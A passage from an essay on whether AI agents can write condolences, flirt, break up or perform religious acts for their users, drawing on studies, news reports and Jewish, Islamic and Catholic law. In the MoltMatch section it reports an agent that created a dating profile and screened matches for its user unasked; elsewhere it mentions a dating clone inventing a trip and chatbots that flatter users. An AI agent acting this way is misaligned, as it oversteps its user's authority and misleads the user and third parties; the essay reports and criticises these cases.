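All these penalties depend on people knowing about the AI. Zhu and Molnar found that recipients rarely suspect it, so a sender who doesn't mention it will usually keep her reputation, though she may still feel guilty. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of participants imagined using AI to write messages to loved ones, including appreciation emails, birthday cards and love letters. In every scenario, they felt guiltier than when they imagined writing the message themselves.

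The researchers attribute the guilt to a "source-credit discrepancy", a gap between who seems to have written the message and who actually did. In support of this, participants felt just as guilty when they imagined that a friend had secretly written the message as when they imagined using AI. If the guilt came specifically from using a machine, they should have felt less guilty when a friend wrote it. Hass also told ABC News that people who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who hadn't, which counts against the idea that the guilt is only unease about an unfamiliar tool. However, the participants were only imagining these situations, and someone who sends AI-written birthday wishes every month might have stopped feeling guilty about it.

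If senders feel guilty because they hide their use of AI, admitting it should help. Hass expects that it would, in an interview for TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, but warns that the sender could feel worse if the recipient is hurt. The British studies suggest that recipients may well be hurt, because people who judge these messages mind the missing effort, and admitting to AI use doesn't make up for that. So a sender who has used AI can hide it and feel guilty, or admit it and lose some standing. Zhu and Molnar assume that senders who understand this will hide it. Scrupulous senders will find that harder than careless ones, so guilt will restrain them more, even though they were already less likely to send something hollow.

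Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggested to ABC News that people shouldn't use AI to write their wedding vows if they would be uncomfortable telling their partner. The test is useful, but its result depends on the sender's temperament. A thoughtless groom may be comfortable admitting that ChatGPT wrote his vows, while an anxious one may dread admitting that he used it only to check his grammar.

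People also seem to judge their own use of AI by a different standard. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, trace people's worries to differences between what they expect of others' use of AI and of their own. All the participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) had asked AI for suggestions on how to communicate, yet a few found it insincere when other people did the same. One, Phoebe, felt that others were taking a shortcut in getting to know her. Even people who used generative AI at least every other day were only slightly more lenient than others towards senders who disclosed using it, according to Molnar's account for the University of Michigan.

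This needn't be hypocrisy. Ruth could hold Daniel to the same standard as herself and still judge him more harshly, because she has less evidence of his effort than of her own. She knows how long she thought about Daniel before she opened the agent, and which of its sentences she threw away. When Daniel uses AI, she knows only what the finished message says and that AI helped write it.

### The Vanderbilt letter

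In the best-known public case, Vanderbilt University had to apologise in early 2023 for a letter about the Michigan State shooting. The letter encouraged students to "reflect on the impact of such an event" and help make the campus safe and inclusive. A line in it credited ChatGPT. Weirich points out that the content was not insincere and that nobody could object to the wording.

The anger fits the British findings on effort better than it fits a complaint about dishonesty, since the university had named its source and people objected to what it had admitted. The case also shows that disclosure can fail as a remedy. A line disclosing AI use might be harmless in a parking notice, but it caused offense in a letter about people who had been killed.

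A university's letter after a frightening event shows students that someone in charge stopped to think about them, even though they know that staff draft such letters and don't imagine that a university grieves. The credit to ChatGPT made it doubtful that anyone had. The staff might have talked for an hour about what students needed to hear and used ChatGPT only to phrase it, but students had no way to know.

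Other research suggests that this was more than a reaction to a new technology. Givi and colleagues mention a finding that people dislike AI-written messages from companies most when they expect personal effort, as when a boss expresses sympathy after a tragedy, and much less when the messages announce routine staff changes. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which a fictitious company apologised for a data breach. Participants who learned that ChatGPT had helped with the statement found it less sincere and empathetic, and were less willing to forgive the company. So people care whether official condolences and apologies are sincere, even though they know that no single person is speaking.

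Weirich also gives a reason to use AI: writing about grief can revive the writer's own trauma, so it might be a mercy to let a program that feels nothing produce the first draft. This reason is fairly weak for a university, where another member of staff can usually take over, but stronger for Ruth. If her father died recently, she may not be able to write to Daniel from scratch, and no colleague can be sorry in her place. With a draft to read and correct, she might send a late, slightly stiff note instead of none at all.

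### When the recipient knows the sender

The participants in these experiments judged invented people. They knew little about the sender beyond the message and the use of AI, so it is unsurprising that the AI affected their opinion. Ruth and Daniel, however, have worked together for years, and Daniel knows that Ruth covered his shifts while his mother was ill. He may barely care how she wrote a note, or he may mind more than a stranger would because he expected better from her. The experiments can't show which reaction is more common.

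Claessens and colleagues studied only British people, but Zhu and Molnar found strong disapproval of disclosed AI use among Americans, so the studies' geographical limits are less of a problem than they first appear. A more serious gap concerns customs. In many communities people offer condolences in a set religious or traditional phrase, and a mourner there may not expect original wording but instead notice who came and who wrote. If so, an agent that supplied the correct phrase would take little away from the condolence, although an agent that sent it without telling the user would still be a problem.

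The few accounts from recipients are mixed. Collins mentions a newlywed on Reddit who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT to write his wedding vows. But most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* saw another person's use of AI as a sign of real effort to build or keep a relationship. Cindy thought a man's use of AI showed that he was working hard to understand their relationship and wanted it to continue. Kelly found out that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. "It felt really warm," she said, and she almost cried.

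The interviews covered only a few people, all of whom used AI for similar purposes themselves, so they were likely to be sympathetic. Even so, they show recipients making comparisons that the experiments leave out. Claessens and colleagues compared AI users with people who did the same task unaided, and an assisted love letter looks like less work than an unaided one. Kelly instead compared her mother's conversation with a chatbot to how her mother had behaved before, and it was extra work by that standard. The newlywed presumably compared the vows with ones her husband could have written himself. A recipient's reaction may therefore depend on what she thinks the sender would have done without AI.

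The two cases also differ in how much each person delegated to AI. Kelly's mother asked for advice and then had to talk to her daughter herself, while the husband, according to his wife, got the vows from AI.

None of these experiments or interviews asked a bereaved person about a condolence note she had received. Mourners might be more sensitive to AI use than onlookers, or too exhausted to care who wrote the note. Some people keep condolence letters and reread them years afterwards, so a mourner might be grateful for a note in the week of the funeral and disappointed in it later.

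### Agents that call relatives

So far, the user has sent the message herself, but companies are now developing agents that can phone family members. Google's Pixel 11 phones have a feature called Call for Me that has the AI model Gemini call businesses for the user. In October, *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, 2026) reported signs that Google could extend the feature to friends and relatives. Gemini would call someone in the user's contacts to pass on information, or to ask questions and report the answers. Google had not launched this and may never do so.

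Some calls can reasonably be left to an agent. If Ruth's train is late, Gemini can tell her mother when to put dinner on. Asking "How are you feeling after the operation?" is different, even though an agent could report the answer. Ruth's mother may take the question as a sign that her daughter is thinking about her. She may also answer a machine differently, and might just say that she is fine. If Ruth had called herself, she might have noticed that her mother sounded out of breath, or heard about a fall that her mother mentioned only after ten minutes of talking about the neighbours.

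Some companies already specialise in these calls. *'Checkwell Call' Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI To Address Challenges* (Black Enterprise, 2026) describes one that uses AI voice technology to check on older people and reassure family caregivers. A daily check could reveal problems sooner, especially for someone whose children live far away and can't ring every morning. The effect on the relationship depends on how the children use the time it saves. If the machine asks about the tablets, Ruth can spend her Sunday call with her mother on other things. But if she stops calling because the reports are always fine, the machine's calls will have replaced hers.

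A South Korean app called A.I.ways Call answers calls from people with dementia by imitating their relatives' voices, according to Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea*. The app is meant to support the patients emotionally and relieve their carers, and the article notes concerns about safety.

There is a serious argument for letting an app imitate a man's voice to answer calls from his mother, who has dementia. She may ring him again and again in one afternoon, frightened each time and with no memory of the last call. He can't always answer, and a familiar voice may calm her when a recorded greeting would not. Carers already disagree about whether to correct patients who ask for a husband who died long ago, and some think kindness matters more than accuracy. But a carer who goes along with a false belief is there to see whether it helps. With the app,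 the patient believes she is talking to her son, who may not know she rang. If she says she has chest pain, her safety depends on whether the app recognises an emergency and alerts someone. She is also less able than almost any other recipient to discover the imitation or object to it.

The findings on notes and apologies don't carry over easily to such calls. In those experiments, people knew that AI was involved and could think less of the sender for it. A patient who never finds out can't think less of her family for using the app, so the risk of being judged doesn't discourage them from relying on it too much.

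### People who find words difficult

Claessens, who studies the penalty, and the artist Olivia Tai both suggested to ABC News that using AI in personal messages could be justified for partners who don't share a native language and for people with learning disabilities such as dyslexia. Participants in Claessens's studies may be less forgiving, since they thought less of AI users even when those users described good reasons.

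Recipients who assume that using AI shows little effort, and that little effort shows indifference, are especially likely to be wrong about these senders. A man with dyslexia might spend an hour writing a note to Daniel, run it through an AI system, and then spend another half an hour checking that it still says what he meant. Ruth might write hers unaided in five minutes. If Daniel knows only that the man used AI and Ruth didn't, he will wrongly conclude that Ruth took more trouble.

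Glikson and Asscher's experiment is the closest to this situation, because it is set in a multilingual workplace, where people often have to apologise in a second language. Participants didn't penalise limited help, which suggests that a colleague could write to Daniel in Polish and have AI translate it without being judged worse for it. She would still have decided what to say, but she may not be able to judge how the English sounds. A translation can make a plain sentence stiff or gushing, and she would approve it without noticing. Asking the AI to explain the tone, or a friend to read it, would help.

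Correcting spelling for someone with dyslexia is similarly limited. Someone with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can need much more help. She may know exactly what she wants to tell Daniel but be unable to find the words, so there is no draft to correct. She might type "Daniel", "mother" and "sorry", then choose from several sentences that the AI suggests. Although this may look like ghostwriting, she can still fully adopt the words if she can recognise the sentence that fits and reject one that mentions a meeting that never happened. Aphasia sometimes impairs reading too, which makes her approval weaker evidence that she means what the message says. Someone who knows her well may then need to go through it with her.

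People who can't speak face a related choice between speed and exact wording. Many use a device that reads out what they type or select, which is usually far slower than talking, and listeners may lose patience or finish their sentences for them. An AI system that proposes whole sentences could let them keep up with a conversation, but it could also tempt them to accept a sentence that is only roughly right because the exact one would take another minute. That may not matter when ordering coffee, but at a funeral someone might prefer to prepare her own words the night before and have the device read them out. Listeners can see the device, but they can't tell which sentences the AI proposed.

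Some autistic people may be sure that they care but unsure how a particular sentence will affect the reader. Weirich's defence of explicit social scripts applies to them, and they could ask AI for ideas and feedback before writing their own apology. But British participants judged this modest, open use of AI less favourably. A person who uses AI to avoid hurting someone could therefore seem less caring.

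He could explain that he is autistic, and many recipients would probably reconsider. But he would then have to reveal something private to send a sympathy note, which other senders don't have to do. A rule that allowed AI only for people with a recognised need would force all of them to make this kind of disclosure. It would also exclude people who have no diagnosis but have never known what to say when someone dies.

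## Should an agent flirt, date or break up for its user?

Many people also don't know what to say to a stranger on a dating app. Hinge (2026), one of the largest apps, reports that 63 percent of its users struggle with what to write on their profile. Daniel can compare a note from Ruth with years of working alongside her, but a new match has only photographs and text. An agent that writes the text therefore supplies much of what the match knows about the user. If the exchange goes well, the two will also meet in person, where the agent can't help.

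### What the dating apps will write

The big dating apps mostly only give advice, the lowest level of delegation. In December 2025, Hinge launched Convo Starters, which suggests topics for a first message based on a match's profile (Hinge, 2025). For a sports fan, one suggestion is to "ask why they love the sport". A second tool, Prompt Feedback, comments on what users have written about themselves. Neither tool produces text to copy and paste. Hinge's relationship scientist, Logan Ury, advises people to treat AI as "your wingman, not your ghostwriter", because the match will eventually meet the dater and should already know how the dater talks.

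Tinder, which Match Group owns along with Hinge, uses AI mainly to choose profiles and photos. Its Chemistry feature suggests profiles that suit a user's interests, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Its Photo Selector picks profile pictures from the user's phone, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

Bumble has scaled back its plans for AI that acts for users. In December 2023 it added AI-written opening messages to its section for finding friends. Pringle (2024), in *Bumble’s Whitney Wolfe Herd says your dating ‘AI concierge’ will soon date*, reported the founder's vision of a bot that would date hundreds of other people's bots and then tell its user whom to meet. Bee, the assistant Bumble announced in March 2026, instead asks users in private about their values and relationship goals. When it finds a likely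 pair, it tells both people why they might suit each other. The Next Web (2026) reports that Bee leaves the conversation and the date to them, and AI Magazine (2026) adds that Dates, the part of the app built around Bee, doesn't write messages for members. The policy could change again, because Bumble agreed in November 2026 to a $1.3 billion sale to the investment company Ithaca Holdings, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026). The same round-up describes an Indian app, Wavelength, on which an AI voice pitches potential partners to users before they see any photos.

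Dating companies can't easily stop people from using messages written outside their apps, and their published rules do little to restrict it. Tinder's *Community Guidelines* tell users to be themselves, allow one person per account, and forbid third-party apps that "game the system", but have no rule about AI-written messages. An agent that logs in and swipes by itself probably breaks the rule on third-party apps, while a user who copies a line from ChatGPT probably doesn't. Hinge's AI principles tell users not to misrepresent themselves with AI-generated images, audio or video, and invite them to report misuse, but don't mention AI-generated text.

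### Replies from a screenshot

People who use AI in dating most often use it to draft messages and interpret the replies, according to ABC News, and many ask ChatGPT or Claude. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes specialised "wingman apps", such as Rizz, Winggg and YourMove AI. The user uploads a screenshot of a Hinge or Tinder conversation and gets suggested replies. YourMove AI advertises that it will put "your texting on cruise control".

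In *Are A.I. Clones the Future of Dating?*, the New York Times reporter Eli Tan (2024) describes using Rizz for over a month to answer people who responded to a karaoke question on his dating profile. When one match wasn't a karaoke fan, Rizz suggested "a duet over coffee instead". He went on a few real dates with its help, though he was usually embarrassed to tell his dates he had used it. Tan sent each message himself, but he had decided beforehand to send whatever Rizz proposed, so in practice he had given it a standing instruction.

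Rizz's co-founder Roman Khaves told Tan that daters have always sent screenshots to friends for advice. That's true, and friends often write the reply too. But Rizz can write every message the dater sends until the date, while friends get bored or go to bed, so the dater soon has to carry on without them.

### Agents that date each other first

Volar, an app that started in Austin, Texas, in December 2023, delegated the whole first conversation to AI avatars. CultureMap's *Artificial Intimacy* explains that the app made an avatar of each user from a short introductory session and had the avatars chat with each other. Co-founder Ben Chiang told The Washington Times (2024) that this let people skip the icebreakers, or start "on the second date rather than the first". More than 2,000 people had used the trial version by late January 2024.

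Tan's Volar clone could message hundreds of profiles a week, but it imitated him poorly. It kept recommending the Beatles' *Abbey Road* and told another clone that Tan didn't read books, only articles about tech. When he retrained it on his favourite novels, it began mentioning a recent trip to Japan that he had never taken. The clones' "first dates" rarely helped him understand the other person.

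Tan reports that Volar closed in September 2024 because it couldn't raise more money. Scientific American takes the closure as a sign that people still want some involvement in their dating choices. That may be part of the reason, since investors avoid apps that few people want. But start-ups run out of money for many reasons, and Tan's experience suggests that the clones simply weren't good enough. A similar app, Ice, also closed to the public. Neither closure is strong evidence about how people would respond to a more accurate agent, and some companies are still pursuing the idea. According to EFF, Grindr plans for its AI wingman to message other users' agents and book restaurants without human intervention.

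Users delegated far more to Volar than they do to Rizz, but Volar was more honest. Its users had signed up to have avatars talk for them, and Ice showed people whether they were chatting with a bot. By contrast, Tan's matches on Hinge thought the duet over coffee was his own idea.

### MoltMatch

OpenClaw is an agent that people install themselves, connect to a model such as ChatGPT, and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. In February 2026 the news agency AFP investigated MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where these agents flirt for their users. AFP's report, which The Star published as *Hot bots*, describes two failures that need different remedies.

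Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do. The agent made him a dating profile on MoltMatch and started screening potential dates. Luo told AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was.

The agent didn't clearly disobey Luo, since a dating site is a platform and he seems to have set no limits. But by creating a dating profile, it told people he was available, which he hadn't asked it to do. If he had had a girlfriend, the profile could have done real damage. Permission to explore shouldn't include permission to make claims about the user's love life, and the agent could have asked him first. Luo can still fix this by correcting or deleting the profile.

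In the second case, "June Wu" was the third "most wanted" profile on one version of the site, with nine matches. Its photos showed June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt very vulnerable because she hadn't given consent. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures.

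If Chun is right, the agent may have done exactly what its user wanted. In that case, a confirmation step would have been useless, because the user would have approved something they had no right to approve. Chong was neither the user nor a recipient, so she couldn't stop the agent or even notice it. The site would have had to protect her, for example by checking that whoever opens an account is the person in the photos.

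### Who uses AI in dating, and who paid to find out

Companies with something to sell paid for most of the surveys. The dating company Match, working with researchers at the Kinsey Institute, found that 26 percent of US singles used AI to enhance their dating, according to Scientific American. That was a 333 percent rise in a year, which implies a starting point of about 6 percent. The dating app Hily surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and found that 82 percent of Gen Z daters and 87 percent of millennials used AI while dating online, DatingNews reports. Part of the gap between the surveys must come from who answered, since many single people don't date online. "Using AI" can also mean anything from checking punctuation to sending replies written by Rizz for a month.

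In the Hily survey, 69 percent of Gen Z and 74 percent of millennials also called AI use on dating apps inauthentic. If the percentages describe the same people, at least half of each group both used AI and called doing so inauthentic.

Norton, which sells security software, found in 2025 that six in ten dating app users believed they had come across an AI-written conversation. They may have been wrong, because people are bad at recognising AI text. *AI Companion Apps Are a Dating Deal-Breaker for Many Singles* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on Match Group's June 2026 survey of 1,000 US singles, in which most were comfortable with using AI to polish a bio, think of date ideas or translate messages. Hinge's research found that 52 percent of Gen Z AI users had used AI to "vibe-check" a message before sending it. The Match Group and Hinge results both favour the kind of help that Match Group's apps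 provide.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial information company, has less of a stake. It had the polling firm Attest survey nearly 1,000 Americans in May 2025. Gen Z respondents were less comfortable than millennials with AI answering their messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout*. Nearly half of all respondents had no trouble making a profile without AI, Fortune (2025) reports. None of these figures shows how many people let an agent hold a conversation without reading it.

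### The hidden third party

Wang and Luppi, whose collection of posts about AI and couples came up earlier, coined the term "covert triad" for a relationship in which one partner secretly uses AI to help write their side of the conversation. They borrow the idea of a triad from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that adding a third person to a pair changes the relationship because it makes mediation, alliances and secrets possible. In their view, AI becomes a third party when it interprets the partner and proposes what to say and why, but not when it only corrects spelling.

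To build their collection, the researchers searched Reddit, video sites and the press for phrases such as "used ChatGPT for apology" and "boyfriend using AI to text me". They kept 55 of about 200 Reddit posts and 41 of 300 videos, and added 35 essays and articles, all from 2023 to 2026. They labelled recurring ideas, such as worries about deceit, and grouped the labels into themes. Of the 131 items, 62 came from AI users and 26 from partners on the receiving end. The rest were commentary, journalism, satire and advertising.

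Many users thought their feelings could be authentic even if the phrasing wasn't their own. "The feelings are mine," one wrote, adding that the wording only helped to get them across. Others disagreed, and one argued that an apology isn't really coming from someone who needs AI to write it. Partners who found out by accident were often the angriest. One wife learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and every apology over several months. The most popular reply to her post objected mainly to the lying.

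The users have a point, since people can mean words they didn't write. But the wife can't check what her husband feels, so she has to take his word for it just after discovering that he misled her about the cards.

The distinction also works better for couples than for strangers. A husband may already love his wife and be looking for words to say so. Tan had no feelings about the person who disliked karaoke, and nobody expected him to at that stage. A new match wants to find out what he is like, and the way he phrases things is part of that.

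Couples can use an AI openly. One couple who kept having the same argument about chores turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to "translate" each of them to the other. The woman wrote that it helped "because neither of us had to be the bad guy". But when users confessed afterwards, bad reactions far outnumbered good ones in the collection, although the search terms would have turned up more of the bad ones.

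### Senders who feel honest and recipients who feel duped

Lennart Ante, a professor at Constructor University, interviewed people from English-language online dating communities for a 2026 study of what he calls the Cyrano effect. According to the university's *Love at first prompt?*, 23 of them had used language models to write profiles or messages, and 22 suspected or knew that a match had done so.

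Most of the senders didn't think they were cheating, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026), a summary from an institute that Ante co-founded. One woman called herself "great in person but terrible at texting" and used AI to phrase thoughts she already had. Someone writing in a second language wanted matches to judge personality, not phrasing. Ante calls this "prosthetic authenticity", in which people treat AI as a corrective lens that shows their real self more clearly. Other senders saw early dating as a numbers game and AI as a quick way to get to the real conversation on the date.

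Recipients used words like "violated" and "duped". One man had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that her words were scripted. Some had started testing their matches by planting a typo or some slang to see whether it came back. One found this exhausting, like having to be a forensic linguist just to have a conversation. These recipients also suspect people who happen to write well.

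The senders and recipients hadn't matched with each other, so we can't know from the interviews whether the woman who was terrible at texting hurt anyone. Some recipients only suspected AI and could have been mistaken. People with a bad experience may also have been more willing to volunteer. Still, both groups can be right about their own experiences, since only the sender knows which thoughts came before the AI's phrasing.

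### Is the small talk a chore or a test?

One argument for agents is that app dating can be tiresome. In naTemat's *ChatGPT odpowiada za mnie na Tinderze, faceci są zachwyceni*, Emilia, a 41-year-old Polish woman with a school-age child and a demanding job, compares looking for a partner on Tinder to a second job. She would have to chat for hours before any meeting, so she lets ChatGPT do it. Talking to strangers also makes people anxious, which is partly why Chiang built Volar. He thinks it's awkward at first even for people who are good at it.

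Emilia's reason is easy to sympathise with, but her method saves only her own time. The man at the other end still spends his evening writing thoughtful answers to ChatGPT. When both people knowingly send agents, as on Volar, the arrangement is fair and neither wastes an evening, but it is still unclear whether the agents can find out anything worth knowing.

Suppose Ruth joins a dating app and matches with Tom. Two accurate agents could establish in a second whether he wants children, smokes or plans to move to Canada, and Ruth would lose nothing by leaving that to them. But she also wants to know whether Tom asks questions back, what he does when she disagrees with him, and whether they make each other laugh. Nobody can look these things up in advance, because they depend on how the two of them behave together. If their agents' chat goes well, that may only be because language models tend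 to be agreeable.

Ury similarly tells daters that what they say, how they interpret the replies and whether they carry on "have to stay yours". Otherwise, she argues, they may end up with someone who fell for a version of them that doesn't exist. McKeever and Brunning (2025), in *Experts warn of an ‘intimate authenticity crisis’*, also oppose leaving early conversations to AI.

A defender of agents could argue that texting is a bad test of whether two people fit, because it favours quick, witty typists and leaves out the voice, face and gestures through which people normally get to know each other. Contexts, a sociology magazine, asks whether authenticity in dating was ever possible, and daters did choose flattering photos and polish their anecdotes long before ChatGPT. But if texting is a bad test, the obvious remedy is to do less of it. Bee tries this by introducing two people and leaving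 them to talk. Ruth could also write "I'm hopeless at texting, do you want to get coffee on Thursday?", and it would hardly matter if an agent had suggested it.

That leaves plenty of room for coaching. The dating coach Erika Ettin would limit AI to proofreading, after people have done their own thinking, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026). This seems too strict for someone flirting in a second language, who may need whole sentences. The same article offers a better idea, which is for the chatbot to ask questions and help the user work out a reply without supplying one. Shy people would get some practice that way, whereas if the agent does all the flirting, they will be just as nervous on the date and have less experience.

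### The first meeting without the agent

Some of Ante's senders dreaded their first dates because they would have to play, unaided, the witty, confident character they had built up in the chat. One compared this to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself. NextDraft's *Cyrano Thyself* quotes a Guardian report about a woman whose match stumbled through small talk and kept checking his phone. "I felt like I was sitting opposite someone I'd never even spoken to," she said, which was nearly true if AI wrote most of his messages.

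If Ruth hasn't read her agent's chat with Tom, she also faces the same trouble as with Daniel in the corridor. She can read the chat on the bus, but if the agent made up a trip to Japan, as Tan's clone did, she has to keep up the story or explain where it came from.

It isn't clear how often AI makes first dates worse. Many app users report matches who were engaging in text and boring in person, but some dates were dull before chatbots too, and Scientific American found no studies on whether people who use AI get more dates. Some people should come across better in person than in AI-written messages. Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old in San Francisco, told ABC News that she finds it hard to start conversations on apps but is comfortable doing so in person. A match who receives an AI-written opening line from her will probably like her more when they meet.

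Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student in Los Angeles, can see the benefit of using AI for icebreakers, but would consider it a "small red flag" if someone kept using it after that. This seems about right, because an opening line commits people to very little and the other person soon has better evidence of what the user is like. After three weeks of messages, a match may have turned down other people, booked a train or decided to sleep with the user, partly because of what those messages seemed to reveal. A user who has relied on AI for that long should say so before the other person makes such a decision.

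### The break-up message

A break-up message has to make clear that the relationship is over, without leaving false hope or being needlessly cruel. It doesn't have to show what the sender is like, and the sender won't have to live up to it on a first date. In this respect it is more like a resignation letter than a love letter. A resignation takes effect because the employee has decided to leave, even if someone else wrote the letter.

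The case for using AI to break up is fairly strong after two or three dates, when the usual alternative is silence. Dani Cohen, a 27-year-old business owner in San Diego, told ABC News that she would much rather get an AI-written farewell than be "ghosted", or cut off without a word. A short, kind, accurate note gives her what she needs. The sender should still read it, if only because chatbots tend to soften bad news, and "I'm not in the right place for this at the moment" suggests that she could try again later.

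People whose partner leaves them after several years usually expect a conversation, and most will first ask why. An agent that handles the replies would have to guess at its user's reasons or make them up, and the recipient might go over those reasons for years. The agent might also start to bargain and offer a trial separation that its user never considered. But rehearsing with a chatbot beforehand may help someone be both clearer and gentler when they talk to their partner.

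The decision to leave needs more care than the wording. A chatbot usually hears only one side of a quarrel, and ABC News warns that many chatbots try to please their users and so tend to tell them they are right. Someone who asks for a break-up text in the middle of a fight could get a well-written one within seconds, before cooling down. Showing the chatbot the partner's side would help a little, but it means handing over the partner's private messages. One person in a study that Wang and Luppi cite balked at this because "it's also their texts".

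People aren't expected to have a conversation about breaking up when their partner is violent or controlling. A woman leaving such a partner may have good reason to let an agent send the message while she is somewhere safe, and to have it save the replies as evidence without showing them to her. She should still choose the moment herself, because an agent acting on a standing instruction could send the message too early and put her in danger.

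## Can an agent pray, preach or counsel for someone?

In Jewish law, a husband can end his marriage by sending someone else to hand his wife the bill of divorce. But he can't send anyone to sit for him in a sukkah, the temporary hut in which Jews eat during an autumn festival. Religious lawyers have long had to work out which acts people can leave to a proxy and who can serve as one. An AI agent might be ruled out because nobody can do the act for someone else, or because the proxy has to be a person.

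### Elephants, monkeys and golems in Jewish law

The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law, has a general rule that a person's agent is like himself. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, traces the rule to the Passover lamb. Exodus requires the whole community to slaughter the lamb, but only one person does it, so his act must count for everyone. Men and women can also become betrothed through agents, and farmers can have agents set aside their tithes. Even public prayer works partly in this way. The prayer leader is the congregation's emissary, and a mistake in his prayer is a bad sign for the people who sent him.

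The rule doesn't cover commandments that a person must perform with their own body. According to dafyomi.co.il's *For Which Mitzvos Does Shelichus Help?*, a medieval commentator known as the Tosfos Rid explained that a husband who sends an agent to deliver a divorce is still the one who divorces, but a man who sends an agent to sit in a sukkah has done nothing himself. Divrei Chaim (2008) gives a later commentator's similar answer about tefillin, the small leather boxes of scripture that Jews strap on for prayer. If Reuven puts them on for Shimon, they are on Reuven's body, not Shimon's. Rabbi Michael Abraham says more generally that an agent can bring about a legal effect for the sender, but can't do something that requires the sender's own direct action.

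Rabbis disagree about some cases, such as whether a father can use an agent to redeem his firstborn son, a ceremony in which he gives money to a priest. The Talmud says it is better to perform a commandment oneself, even when the law permits an agent.

A machine faces a further obstacle because an agent for religious duties usually has to be bound by the same law as the sender. The Talmud discusses this using animals. Observant Jews may walk only a limited distance on the Sabbath, but they can extend the limit by having food put in a certain place beforehand. If the sender gives the food to an elephant or a monkey, the delivery doesn't count unless the sender watches the animal and another person is there to receive the food. Later rabbis called this kind of carrying "the act of a monkey", and used the idea to let husbands send a bill of divorce by courier to an agent in the wife's town.

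Nevins infers that an animal or a machine can do the middle part of a religious act if a person bound by the commandment begins and completes it. The law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved his ruling by 18 votes to none. The ruling allows a robot to bring a prayer book to someone who can't get out of bed, but not to do the praying. Nevins applies the same test to visiting the sick and comforting the bereaved, which are also commandments.

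By that test, Ruth begins and completes her condolences to Daniel if she asks for a draft, reads it and sends it. If her agent writes to him on a standing instruction, she began the act months ago and nobody on her side completed it. There is reason to be stricter about the last step in Ruth's case, because her agent also chooses the words, while the monkey only carries the food.

Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem, a human figure that a mystic has brought to life, could count towards the quorum of ten that Jewish public prayer requires. In a Talmudic story, Rabbi Zeira turns such a creature back to dust. Ashkenazi reasoned that Zeira wouldn't have destroyed anything useful, so the creature can't have counted towards the quorum. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, compared the golem, which couldn't speak, to an animal in human form.

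AI systems can speak, so Emden's comparison no longer settles the question. Nevins relies instead on what he thinks machines lack, such as the ability to feel responsible, fear failure or love. His conclusion therefore depends on a view of machine minds that some philosophers dispute. He could have reached the same conclusion more simply from his own account of agency, because a machine has no religious obligations to fulfil.

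The same point helps settle who is to blame when an agent does wrong. A man who steals on someone else's orders is liable himself, because he should have obeyed God instead. But the Talmud makes an exception for an agent that can't refuse, such as a courtyard, which legally "acquires" whatever lands in it. Scribe Quarterly (2025) argues that whipping a self-driving car would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat, so liability stays with the person.

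In *Chukat 5785*, Nevins (2025) returns to the subject now that agents can make appointments and buy plane tickets. He asks whether a machine could suffer shame, fines or execution for doing wrong. He thinks it can't bear responsibility, so he concludes that people shouldn't let it act without effective oversight.

### Effort and intention in Islamic law

Islamic jurists draw a similar line, and one classic explanation is that some worship requires personal effort. In the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century manual of Islamic law, al-Marghinani separates worship that uses money, worship that uses the body, and worship that uses both. A deputy can pay someone's alms, because the money reaches the poor either way. Nobody can perform the daily prayers for another person, because their purpose is the worshipper's own exertion. The pilgrimage to Mecca takes both money and physical effort, and a deputy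 can make it only for someone who is unable to go.

The permission comes from a report about a woman whose father was too old to sit steadily on his mount. She asked Muhammad whether she could make the pilgrimage for her father, and he said yes. The deputy must intend the pilgrimage for the person he represents, and many jurists also require him to have made his own first.

In Islamic belief, God already knows what a worshipper feels, so the effort of praying can't be a signal of sincerity, as effort is in an apology. It must matter for another reason, perhaps because praying changes the person who does it. Having an agent pray instead, even perfectly, would not change that person.

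The need for intention, or *niyya*, would also rule out a machine where a human deputy is acceptable. *AI Authority and Intention in Religious Decision Making*, published by Singapore's Islamic council (MUIS), describes someone who saw *niyya* as the difference between generative AI and a radio that carries the call to prayer. The radio passes on the call of a man who means it, whereas a language model can produce religious words that nobody meant. Some jurists are strict even about older technology. In 1986 the Muslim World League's council of jurists in Mecca ruled that a mosque can't replace its live call to prayer with a recording.

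*Artificial Intelligence An Assistant or a Mufti*, from Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, adds a legal objection. A mufti, who gives opinions on Islamic law, must be a Muslim who is accountable for his actions, and the department points out that AI is neither accountable nor alive. A more accurate model wouldn't meet this objection. But in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, the department advises scholars neither to reject AI absolutely nor to rely on it entirely.

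### Catholic weddings and confessions

The Catholic Church lets people marry by proxy. Under its Code of Canon Law, the absent bride or groom must choose the proxy and give them a written mandate to marry one particular person. The proxy must carry out the task personally. If the absent partner revokes the mandate before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid, even if the proxy and the other partner don't know.

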